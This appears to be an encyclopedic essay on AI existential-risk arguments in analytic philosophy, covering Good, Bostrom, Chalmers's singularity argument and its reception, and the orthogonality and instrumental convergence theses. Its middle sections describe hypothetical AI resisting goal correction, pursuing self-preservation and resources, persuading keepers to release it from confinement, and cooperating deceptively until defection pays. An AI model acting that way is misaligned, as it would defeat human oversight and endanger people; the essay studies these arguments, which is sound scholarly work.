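# AI risk arguments in academic analytic philosophy, 2010 to 2026

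## The argument, and where it stood in philosophy before 2010

AI risk arguments are arguments that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or another global disaster. Science fiction writers and a few computer scientists had made them for decades before they got much attention from analytic philosophers, who work by stating arguments explicitly and testing their premises. In 2010 the interdisciplinary *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published *The Singularity*, a 59-page article in which the philosopher of mind David Chalmers asked what happens when machines become more intelligent than people (Chalmers 2010). In 2025 *Philosophical Studies*, a leading general journal, devoted an issue to AI safety; the online catalogue of the Dutch national library, Digitale Bibliotheek, lists 22 papers covering nearly 600 pages. In 2026 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reference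 work philosophers consult most, included a revised section on existential risk from AI in its entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*.

### The argument in two steps

Vincent Müller, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, gives the classic argument in two steps. With a little tidying, they look like this:

1. AI systems will come to exceed human intelligence and will leave human control.
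2. If that happens, a catastrophe for humanity is likely.
3. So a catastrophe for humanity is likely.

The usual argument for the claim about superintelligence is that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine better than people at all intellectual work would therefore be better at designing machines, and its successors could be better still. The claim about catastrophe rests on the idea that a system far more intelligent than people could get its way against them and might have goals incompatible with human survival. Müller notes that such systems might end human life simply because they do not care about it.

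This reasoning assumes that a system can be intelligent without being benevolent, which philosophers in the Kantian tradition have denied. It also assumes that systems with many different goals would seek the same useful things, such as resources. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, later named these assumptions the "orthogonality thesis" and the "instrumental convergence thesis".

People reject different steps of the argument. Müller counts the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, among those who expect superintelligence to arrive and to go well. Others doubt that it will arrive.

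The literature often distinguishes between existential and catastrophic risks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Catastrophic risk also includes globally devastating harm from which people could recover. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic but not existential. An existential catastrophe could occur even without extinction, for example if people lived comfortably but had permanently lost what matters most to them. Usage varies, and Müller mostly reserves "existential risk" for extinction.

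Philosophers call a restatement like the numbered one above a reconstruction, and they test it for validity and soundness. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All machines are made of steel; a laptop is a machine; so a laptop is made of steel" is valid but unsound. An author can nearly always make an argument valid by adding a premise, and the dispute then moves to whether the premises are true. Chalmers gave this as his reason for the method. Once someone has written out the premises of a speculative argument, its opponents can see exactly which ones they have to deny, and everyone can weigh the consequences of denying them.

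The two-step argument is valid, but only because its first premise is that AI systems *will* leave human control. Few people are that sure. Suppose someone thinks the first premise is 60 per cent probable, and that catastrophe is 60 per cent probable if the premise is true. The probability of catastrophe by this route is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, which is below one half even though the probability of each step is above it. Adding more uncertain premises lowers the probability further, although even a probability far below one half could matter a great deal when the outcome is human extinction.

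### How philosophers publish

Where a paper appears is evidence of how philosophers regard its topic, but some kinds of publication are much stronger evidence than others.

A general journal such as *Mind*, *The Philosophical Review* or *Philosophical Studies* takes papers from every part of philosophy. The editor sends a submission, usually without the author's name, to one or two experts for peer review, and leading journals reject most submissions. Referees ask whether a paper is competent, new and of interest to philosophers who work on other things. They do not certify its conclusion, and the same editor may publish a refutation a year later. One acceptance is weak evidence that a topic has become established in philosophy, since it may reflect the taste of three people. A run of papers by unconnected authors over several years is much better evidence.

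Specialist journals serve people who already work on a topic, and their referees take its importance for granted. A long record in these journals shows that a research community exists, but philosophers outside it may never have read them. Löhr's *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"* introduced one of the newest specialist journals. Interdisciplinary journals publish work that falls between departments for readers from several fields, so a philosopher can publish there without having persuaded many other philosophers that the subject is philosophy.

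Any of these journals may run a special issue, for which the editors announce a theme, appoint a guest editor and set a deadline. In 2023, for instance, the University of Illinois Press's *Call for Papers* invited submissions for two issues of *American Philosophical Quarterly* on AI, one under Luciano Floridi on its ethics and one under Selmer Bringsjord on whether AI systems can be moral agents. A special issue shows that the editors thought a theme worth covering and expected enough people to write on it. But the call itself prompts people to write papers, and an organisation with an interest in the theme can start the process. The *Philosophical Studies* issue of 2025 grew out of a fellowship for philosophers run in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation. Special issues may also affect citation counts. The editors of *Topoi*, another philosophy journal, tell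 prospective authors that articles in special issues often attract more citations than regular papers do. They have an obvious reason to say so, but if they are right, a much-cited paper may owe some of its citations to having appeared in a special issue.

A target article is a long paper that editors publish along with commentaries and the author's replies to them. Chalmers's 2010 article became one after the fact. In *Introduction*, Awret (2012) recalls discussing the plan for commentaries with Chalmers during a consciousness conference in Tucson. The plan produced more than 20 commentaries, enough for two special issues, from contributors who included philosophers, AI researchers, biologists and science fiction writers. That number reflects the guest editor's energy at least as much as spontaneous interest. The content of the commentaries is more informative, because each commentator had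 to take a position on Chalmers's stated premises. The format is still in use. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025, *AI Survival Stories*) answered their critics one by one in *Philosophy of AI*.

Survey journals and encyclopedias take up a topic later, because an editor has reason to want an overview only when the literature has grown large enough to need one. *Philosophy Compass* prints overviews for philosophers who are new to an area, and D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's "Artificial Intelligence" (2025) reviewed approaches to AI safety there. The editors of the Stanford Encyclopedia commission entries from specialists and ask them to keep the text current. Teachers assign these entries, so students tend to learn an argument in the version the entry gives. Publishing a survey or an entry does not amount to endorsing the argument. Müller himself writes that the discussion of existential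 risk can be fruitful even for someone who thinks such an outcome very improbable.

### The literature before 2010

Stories about rebellious machines are older than computers. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play, the source of the word "robot", the robots rise up after people give them feelings. According to Müller, the statistician I. J. Good was the first to present this fear as something actual AI research might lead to.

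In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

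The passage takes up a few lines of a 58-page paper. Good devotes most of the rest to meaning, memory and a theory of how groups of neurons produce thought, because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits. He based the paper on talks he had given at a conference in a neuropsychiatric institute and at a meeting of electrical engineers, according to a note of his reproduced in the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964*. The paper appeared in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, a series for computing specialists.

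Good was not an alarmist either. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." When Chalmers quoted his passage on the intelligence explosion in 2010, he stopped just before the condition about docility, and Awret stopped at the same place two years later. That condition is the passage's only hint of danger, so readers of the shortened quotation see an argument that superintelligence will come but no suggestion that anyone might fail to control it.

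For more than three decades afterward, the idea circulated mainly outside universities. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace it through the work of the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and Kurzweil's optimistic bestsellers. In a 1993 essay, Vinge called the coming change "the singularity" and mentioned human extinction as a possible result. The astronomer Martin Rees placed both men at or beyond "the visionary fringe". In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute to build safe advanced AI. The institute later shifted its focus to the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

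The catastrophe half of the argument took recognisable shape in a short paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In what he called a "cartoonish sketch", Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence would probably have no rival, because it could plan better than anyone and invent technologies that nobody else had. What happened next would depend on its top goal, which need not resemble a human one. His example was a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

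The machine also wouldn't choose to change its goal later. An agent judges its options by the goals it has at the time, and a paperclip maker that came to want something else would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom found this reassuring because it implies that a superintelligence with friendly goals would choose to keep them. But if the programmers made a mistake in setting the original goal, the machine would resist correction and turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

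In the paper, Bostrom judged that the overall risk would be lowest if people built a superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, because it could protect humanity from other dangers, such as weapons built with advanced nanotechnology. The six-page paper appeared in a volume from the International Institute of Advanced Studies in Systems Research and Cybernetics.

Two papers published in 2008 developed the argument. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, wrote *The Basic AI Drives* for the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. As Burden and colleagues summarise it, Omohundro held that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself, since it cannot achieve the goal if it no longer exists. He argued in the same way that goal-seeking systems would tend to acquire resources, improve themselves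 and resist changes to their goals. If that is right, the danger in Bostrom's paperclip example does not depend on the goal being silly. Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press collection that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky warned against picturing an AI as a humanlike mind, and argued that a system able to improve itself might go very quickly from modest to overwhelming abilities.

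A philosopher who read only philosophy journals would not have come across any of these four papers. Chalmers remarked on the gap in 2010. He wrote that the subject had not fascinated academic philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, though one might expect it to, and that the discussion had gone on in internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops. He began to think harder about it himself after he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit. His footnote on exceptions names four academic authors, of whom only Bostrom was a philosopher by profession; the others were the economist Robin Hanson, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Chalmers suggested that "perhaps the highly speculative flavor" of the idea had put academics off, and he thought their resistance was a shame.

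The suggestion is plausible but probably incomplete. Mainstream philosophy journals did publish some work on AI, so Müller slightly overstates when he remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that they used to ignore AI and computing altogether. *Mind* published Alan Turing's paper on machine intelligence in 1950, and in 1981 *The Philosophical Review* published Ned Block's argument that a machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent. Both papers are about whether a machine could think, and hardly anyone writing in such journals considered what would happen to people if one could.

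Philosophy journals did sometimes publish speculative papers. In 2003, the year of the paperclip example, *The Philosophical Quarterly* published Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, which is at least as strange an idea. That argument had explicit assumptions and a short calculation that referees could check. The early writing on AI risk was mostly informal, which may have counted against it as much as its subject did. Journals do not publish lists of the papers they reject, so nobody can say how much of the gap in the literature was due to editors rejecting such work and how much to philosophers not writing it.

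## Chalmers's singularity argument, 2010 to 2012

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers defined his terms, numbered his premises and explained how an opponent might resist each step, which the informal writing of earlier decades had not done. He was already famous among philosophers for his work on the "hard problem" of consciousness, which is to explain why brain processes come with any experience at all. He wanted to examine the foundations of his main ideas about AI, which he did not claim were new, and to bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists. He argued first that superintelligence was coming, then considered how people might steer toward a good outcome, and finally asked whether a person could survive "uploading", the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer.

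### The argument and its form

Most writers use "AI" for any artificial intelligence, including a chess program. Chalmers uses it so narrowly that nothing in existence in 2010 would have counted, and he adds two higher levels:

- **AI** is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

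With these terms, and very slightly reworded, the argument is:

1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" covers all three waits in the argument, one of centuries and two of decades. These estimates were cautious for the field. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers thought the main obstacle was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He therefore put little trust in forecasts based on the growing speed of computers. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but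 he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

The argument is valid. If no defeater occurs at any stage, premise 1 gives human-level AI, premise 2 leads from there to AI+, and premise 3 leads from AI+ to AI++. The conclusion includes the same condition, as it must. An opponent therefore has to reject a premise. The first two are bold, but someone could accept both and still expect machines never to be more than a little cleverer than Einstein. Premise 3 rules that out, and the argument depends most heavily on it.

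Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Motivational defeaters are cases where people or machines do not want to continue, or where someone stops them. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. Governments might ban the research, and an AI+ might decline to build a successor because it would gain nothing. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not attempt one, because a foreign power would then be more likely to develop the technology first.

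Only some obstacles to superintelligence count as defeaters. If all of them did, the conclusion would be close to trivial, because it would mean only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. A ceiling on intelligence just above the human level would not count, because the machines would lack the capacity to go further. It would instead make premise 3 false. A war or a ban would count, so a person can accept the whole argument and still expect one of them to prevent superintelligence from ever arriving.

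### The support for each premise

Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The emulation argument starts from the claim that the human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey laws. People will eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. A system that behaves like a human is as intelligent as a human, so there will be AI.

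Several well-known philosophers and scientists had denied a step in this argument. J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held, for different reasons, that no ordinary computer can do what the brain does. Chalmers replied that an AI need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain depends on special quantum processes, as Penrose believed, engineers could try to build machines that use the same processes. John Searle and Ned Block had argued that an emulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers avoided this objection by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. That seems right, and it is especially useful for arguments about risk, because an unconscious machine could be as dangerous as a conscious one. Chalmers took more seriously the possibility that a nonphysical mind influences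 the brain in ways that nobody could copy. He saw little evidence for this but did not consider the question entirely settled.

The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, by mechanical and nonmiraculous means, so people, who do have foresight, should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster. In the 2012 symposium, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom weakened this argument by pointing out that the evolution of intelligence might have been an extraordinary fluke. Observers exist only where intelligence has evolved, so the fact that it evolved on Earth is poor evidence that it evolves easily. Chalmers thought there were good replies, among them that octopuses seem to have evolved intelligence separately, but he conceded that the evolutionary argument should have a secondary role. He also explained why he had allowed centuries for the first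 step. He guessed that scientists would be able to simulate individual brain cells very well by 2100, and he allowed another century for the brain's remaining structure and one more for the body and its surroundings.

Premise 2 relies on the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Chalmers notes that sexual reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better would not produce more intelligent children. Programming is extendible, because programmers can improve nearly all computer programs. If a learning process or artificial evolution produces a human-level AI, its designers can probably improve the process and run it for longer.

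Brain emulation is the main support for premise 1, particularly after the 2012 concession, but it does not directly support premise 2 because it is not an extendible method. Beyond a certain point, making a copy of a human brain more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers saw this problem and answered that emulation would help people find an extendible method, because they could run emulated researchers at high speed, experiment on them and learn how thinking works. This is plausible, but premise 2 then depends on a further discovery that the emulation argument does not provide.

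Premise 3 is a more exact form of Good's intelligence explosion. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Suppose that each system in the series can create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ. Absent defeaters, each will do so. The series then has no last member, and enough steps will add up to AI++. Chalmers argues that AI++ would come "soon after" AI+ because such systems would run on hardware much faster than a brain, so each step should take less time than people needed to build the first AI+.

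Chalmers bases the supposition about what each system can create on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent again, and 49 such steps would multiply human intelligence more than a hundredfold. If each gain were half the one before, the series would level off, a possibility that later critics discussed at length. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, over as many steps as it takes to reach AI++.

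Chalmers offers little direct evidence for the proportionality thesis. His main example is that a fairly small advantage in design ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, while an average person designed nothing of importance. At a talk in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience showed how much the argument depends on the thesis. The teacher noted that teaching includes teaching teachers, so by Good's reasoning a superb teacher could train even better ones and set off a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. Chalmers, who retold the story in 2012, doubted that people could train such a teacher. He also thought it far from clear that a proportionality thesis applies to teaching, since a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion has to show that designing AI differs from teaching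 in these respects.

Premise 3 also assumes that there is one thing called intelligence and that it can be measured in machines as well as people. Many researchers deny this, so Chalmers gives a version of the argument that does without it. It needs only some ability that amplifies itself, and he suggests that programming might be one. Let G(x) measure how much of the ability a system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest value of G among the systems that x could create. The ability amplifies itself if people can create a system with a higher G than their own and if, for any two systems a and b in the series that starts with people, whenever G(a) > G(b),

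G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

In words, a system that is twice as good at programming can create systems that are at least twice as good at programming. It follows that, absent defeaters, G will rise far above the human level. If a high enough G guarantees a high level of an ability that people care about for its own sake, such as scientific reasoning, that ability will rise too. Chalmers notes that this guarantee may hold for some abilities and not for others. He finds it more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

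### What Chalmers said about danger

The argument concludes only that AI++ will exist, and Chalmers declines to say whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad overall. He lists an end to poverty and a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits, and the end of the human race among the possible dangers. But he writes that if a powerful AI+ or AI++ ever has the wrong values, "we can expect disaster (relative to our values) to ensue". He thinks that even if a system valued scientific progress and was neutral, rather than hostile, towards human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers answered that a much more powerful system with very different values would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might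 protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

This warning is only that disaster follows if the values are wrong. To conclude that disaster is likely, one would also need to show that the values will probably be wrong. Chalmers does not claim this or put a probability on it, though he gives reasons for worry. Programmers who write a system's goals directly can choose them, but if a system acquires its abilities by learning or artificial evolution, its makers control only the starting point and the process. Evolution worries him most, because systems that evolved by reproducing themselves are unlikely to defer to another species. Good values might also be lost if an emergency forced a well-meaning system to build a powerful successor at once, with no time to get its values right. And developers racing each other for money or military advantage may ignore precautions.

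Chalmers discusses several precautions. From the standpoint of human self-interest, he sees much to be said for starting with human minds, by enhancing or emulating brains, because the resulting systems would probably have human values, whose faults people at least understand. Designers would have to instil values in other kinds of system, and even well-chosen values could go wrong. A machine designed to fulfil people's values might do so by changing what people value, while a machine that valued the same things as people might compete with them for those things. Chalmers also suggests making early systems averse to creating successors, so that researchers can study each generation before deciding whether to allow the next, though he considers this "very far from foolproof".

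Another precaution is to confine the systems to a simulated world and watch how they behave before letting them act in the real one. Chalmers calls the ideal a "leakproof singularity" and argues that it is unattainable. A simulated world is useless if nobody can observe it, but a superintelligence inside can influence anyone who does. It could promise to cure diseases, or work out from human psychology what would persuade its keepers to release it. The keepers would therefore also have to stop information from getting in, and even then the design of the simulated world might reveal something about the real one. Chalmers concludes that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would, but that confinement is still worth using for earlier and weaker systems. If those turned out badly, he thinks switching them off might be out of the question, since killing conscious systems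 would be a form of genocide, but the keepers could slow the simulation down instead.

Chalmers's argument assumes that a very intelligent system could have almost any values. He traces this assumption to David Hume, who held that values are independent of rationality. Immanuel Kant held instead that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if more intelligent systems are also more rational, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion", and people would have much less to fear. The conclusion would not follow if intelligence does not bring rationality, or if Kant meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality, which a clever machine could lack. Chalmers leaned toward Hume but was not certain.

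Chalmers says that supermoral machines would presumably be benign, but earlier in the paper he allows that replacing humans with other beings might be objectively good if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. A perfectly moral machine that accepted that view might be no safer for people than an indifferent one. So even a reader who agrees with Kant has some reason to worry about human survival.

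### Reception

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York in 2009, before the paper appeared, and was scathing about it. He complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++ and gave no positive reasons to believe the premises. He also thought that the words "absent defeaters" left the argument without content. Chalmers addresses most of these complaints in the published paper, where he defines the three levels, discusses the premises at length and limits what can count as a defeater. Pigliucci also objected that Chalmers had avoided the problem of defining intelligence by appealing to an unspecified quantity G. This objection is stronger, because Chalmers specifies exactly what properties G would need but does not show that programming, or any other real ability, has them.

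Awret's 2012 symposium had 26 contributions. In his reply, Chalmers counted about four that wholeheartedly supported the idea that a singularity is likely, about eleven that were more or less sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and about seven that rejected the idea outright. Only three of those that rejected it engaged with his arguments in detail. The philosopher Prinz (2012), one of the mild sceptics, drew on Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. He argued that if superintelligence is likely, it has probably happened already and we are probably simulated, so our creators will probably destroy us before we can build an AI++ that threatens them. Chalmers answered that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations without watching them and could keep those simulations from causing much danger. Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David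 Chalmers*, praised the paper's clarity and fairness but called it "a mystery story of sorts", and wrote mainly about Chalmers's theory of consciousness.

None of the commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers called this "a mild disappointment", since he suspected that his argument's success depended largely on that thesis. Few philosophers took up the discussion of danger either. Two AI researchers and an economist wrote the three commentaries that dealt mainly with how to manage a singularity. Six of the nine academic philosophers who took part wrote mostly about consciousness, personal identity or connections with theology. Chalmers's reputation brought the subject new readers, but many of them came for the philosophy of mind, which filled much of the paper's long final part on uploading.

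Two contributors said that other problems, such as environmental catastrophe or society's dependence on the internet, deserved more attention. Chalmers replied that if there was even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment. People can accept this case for studying the subject without being convinced by his main argument, and it is hard to fault as long as the number of people stays small.

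The paper's most lasting effect was to give philosophers a careful statement of the case for superintelligence, with its main assumption made explicit so that critics could challenge it. Philosophers did not yet have a comparable statement of the case that superintelligence would be catastrophic, because Chalmers discussed the dangers only informally. Nor did AI risk become a normal topic in philosophy. The paper had appeared in an interdisciplinary journal, and many of the commentaries were invited. Editors grouped the work with speculative topics. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) republished material on uploading from the paper in a collection on uploaded and machine minds, and in 2016 the paper reappeared in an anthology called *Science Fiction and Philosophy*.

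## Specialist journals and edited volumes, 2012 to 2016

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom took up the dangers that Chalmers had discussed only informally. He stated and defended the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. He had already taken the first for granted in his 2003 paperclip paper, and Omohundro had argued for much of the second in 2008. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom added exact statements, many qualifications and replies to objections that philosophers were likely to raise.

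"The Superintelligent Will" (Bostrom 2012) appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a specialist journal on AI, philosophy and cognitive science. In October 2011 Müller, who then taught philosophy at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, held a conference there on the philosophy and theory of AI. Bostrom's paper opens the special issue of invited papers from that conference, *Theory and Philosophy of AI* (Müller 2012). In the second paper Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, compares the field's optimism to the belief that a monkey climbing a tree has made progress toward the moon. The other three papers are about thought, consciousness and computation. Bostrom thanks three anonymous referees, so outside experts had probably read his paper, but he did not have to persuade a general journal that its subject belonged to philosophy.

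### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, which is skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a machine that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

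Bostrom's main reason is that an agent can search for the best plan whatever the plan is for. A chess program's search for the strongest move, for instance, would find the weakest if someone reversed the scoring. He also warns against generalising from people. The minds of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds, however different they seem to us. Even an intelligent alien would be a product of evolution and would probably care about food, injury or offspring. A machine need not care about any of these, and its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

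One objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a very intelligent agent would discover what is good and then want to do it. Hume's theory of motivation would answer this, because it holds that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. But Bostrom does not want to depend on Hume, so he describes three ways his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or engineers might build something so alien that it has nothing much like human beliefs and desires.

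Bostrom's definition of intelligence also supports his argument. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner and therefore intelligent by Bostrom's definition. Similarly, even if every fully rational being would be moral, a machine could plan brilliantly but lack something else that full rationality requires.

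One can therefore worry about superintelligence without first settling the question Chalmers had left open, whether Hume or Kant was right about reason and values. This is a good move, because the danger depends on what a system can bring about, not on whether it counts as rational. But the thesis now covers only skill in choosing means, so anyone who combines it with an argument that superintelligence is coming has to show that an intelligence explosion would increase that same skill. Müller and Michael Cannon later based an objection on this point.

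The thesis also concerns only what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy. He thinks a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values, but he gives little argument for this.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

If machines could have almost any goal, it might seem impossible to predict what they would do. Bostrom thinks there are three ways to make predictions. Designers may succeed in giving a machine the goal they intended, and an emulated brain may keep the motives of the person it came from. The remaining way works even for someone who knows almost nothing about the machine's final goal, because many different final goals call for the same subgoals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that achieving certain subgoals would improve an agent's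 chances for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five:

1. Self-preservation. If an agent's goal lies partly in the future, the agent can usually do more for it by still being around. This gives it a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself.
2. Goal-content integrity, which means keeping its final goals as they are. An agent that came to want something else would probably stop working for what it wants now.
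3. Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, which make success more likely.
4. Technological perfection. Better technology produces more of what the agent wants from the same materials and energy.
5. Resource acquisition. An agent with advanced technology can turn matter, energy, space and time to almost any purpose.

All five have exceptions. Software that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy, which is one reason Bostrom considers keeping one's goals more fundamental than survival. An agent might change its final goals, for example by coming to value promise-keeping for its own sake so that others will trust it in a bargain. An agent with good advisers may not need more intelligence of its own. Bostrom also gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of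 its own brain. An agent may also have reason to oppose new technology, as handloom weavers did when they feared, perhaps rightly, that mechanised looms would make their skills obsolete.

Omohundro had called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He points out that most people file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

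Bostrom argues that a modest goal might not limit how many resources a machine would use. Suppose a machine has made the 32 paperclips that were its goal, and that it is an expected utility maximiser, an agent that chooses the option whose possible outcomes, weighted by probability, have the highest total value for it. To use illustrative figures, if it is 99.9 per cent sure that all 32 meet the specification, and another inspection would make it 99.99 per cent sure, then inspecting them again is worth 0.0009 of the value of success, which is more than it gets by stopping. It will go on inspecting, and acquiring the resources to do so, as long as inspections have no downside for it and it has nothing better to do. A designer could try to break these conditions by giving the machine a slight preference for stopping.

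### What follows from the two theses

Bostrom combines the theses in the example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. The orthogonality thesis implies that such a machine is possible, and the instrumental convergence thesis implies that it would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate anything that threatened it. People might be a threat, and their bodies are a physical resource. He concludes that nobody can simply assume that a superintelligence would be benevolent because it is intelligent, or that it would leave people alone because its goal sounds harmless. Good behaviour would not prove the machine safe either, since it might cooperate only as long as cooperation produced the most digits, and turn on people when it expected more digits without them.

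These conclusions are reasons not to make certain assumptions, but they do not show that catastrophe is likely. An argument for that claim also has to show that people will probably build such a system, that its goal will probably be dangerous, and that it will be powerful enough to achieve that goal. The two theses do not provide a probability for any of this. Even if a wide range of possible goals would be dangerous, that is little evidence about which goals engineers will produce. Builders usually manage to build houses even though most possible arrangements of bricks are not houses. Defenders of the argument need a reason to think that designers will control an AI's goals less reliably than they hope.

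The instrumental convergence thesis also has a gap. Something can improve an agent's chances of achieving its goals without being worth pursuing, because the agent may have better things to do. More money would help most novelists, but many turn down paid work to write. Bostrom partly concedes this in his remarks about trade-offs. His case is strongest for what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals, which could send self-copying spacecraft to other stars by launching just one. For an agent with rivals of similar power, he admits that strategic considerations complicate its reasons in ways nobody fully understands. Critics did not examine this gap closely until the 2020s.

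### Conferences and collections

In his *Report for "The Reasoner"*, written after the Thessaloniki conference, Müller (2011) noted "a move towards respectability" for discussion of the singularity. The conference had 52 speakers. Müller linked four people to this trend, including Bostrom and, on the critical side, Dreyfus.

In 2012 Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, a collection of 20 chapters, most of them with a short commentary by someone else. In one of the six chapters in the part called "Skepticism", "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", Modis argued that natural growth that looks exponential always follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. He estimated that the growth after the point where Kurzweil's curve turns sharply upward would be only about ten times the growth achieved by then. He also pointed out that US GDP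 growth was no longer exponential. The S-curve argument is a reasonable objection to Kurzweil, who extrapolated from trends. It is weaker against Chalmers, because machine intelligence could follow an S-curve and still level off far above the human level. In another chapter, "The Slowdown Hypothesis", Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti questioned whether progress was accelerating at all. Yudkowsky wrote the response to them.

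Bostrom and Müller organised the first conference devoted to the risks of general AI in December 2012, at Oxford. They were based there at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed. They held the event jointly with a meeting of researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence, and Müller (2014), in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, reports that the vast majority of those researchers, about 150 people in all, attended both. The organisers received 39 papers and accepted 11 after double-blind review. Nine articles from the conference appeared in 2014 in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, whose usual readers are AI researchers.

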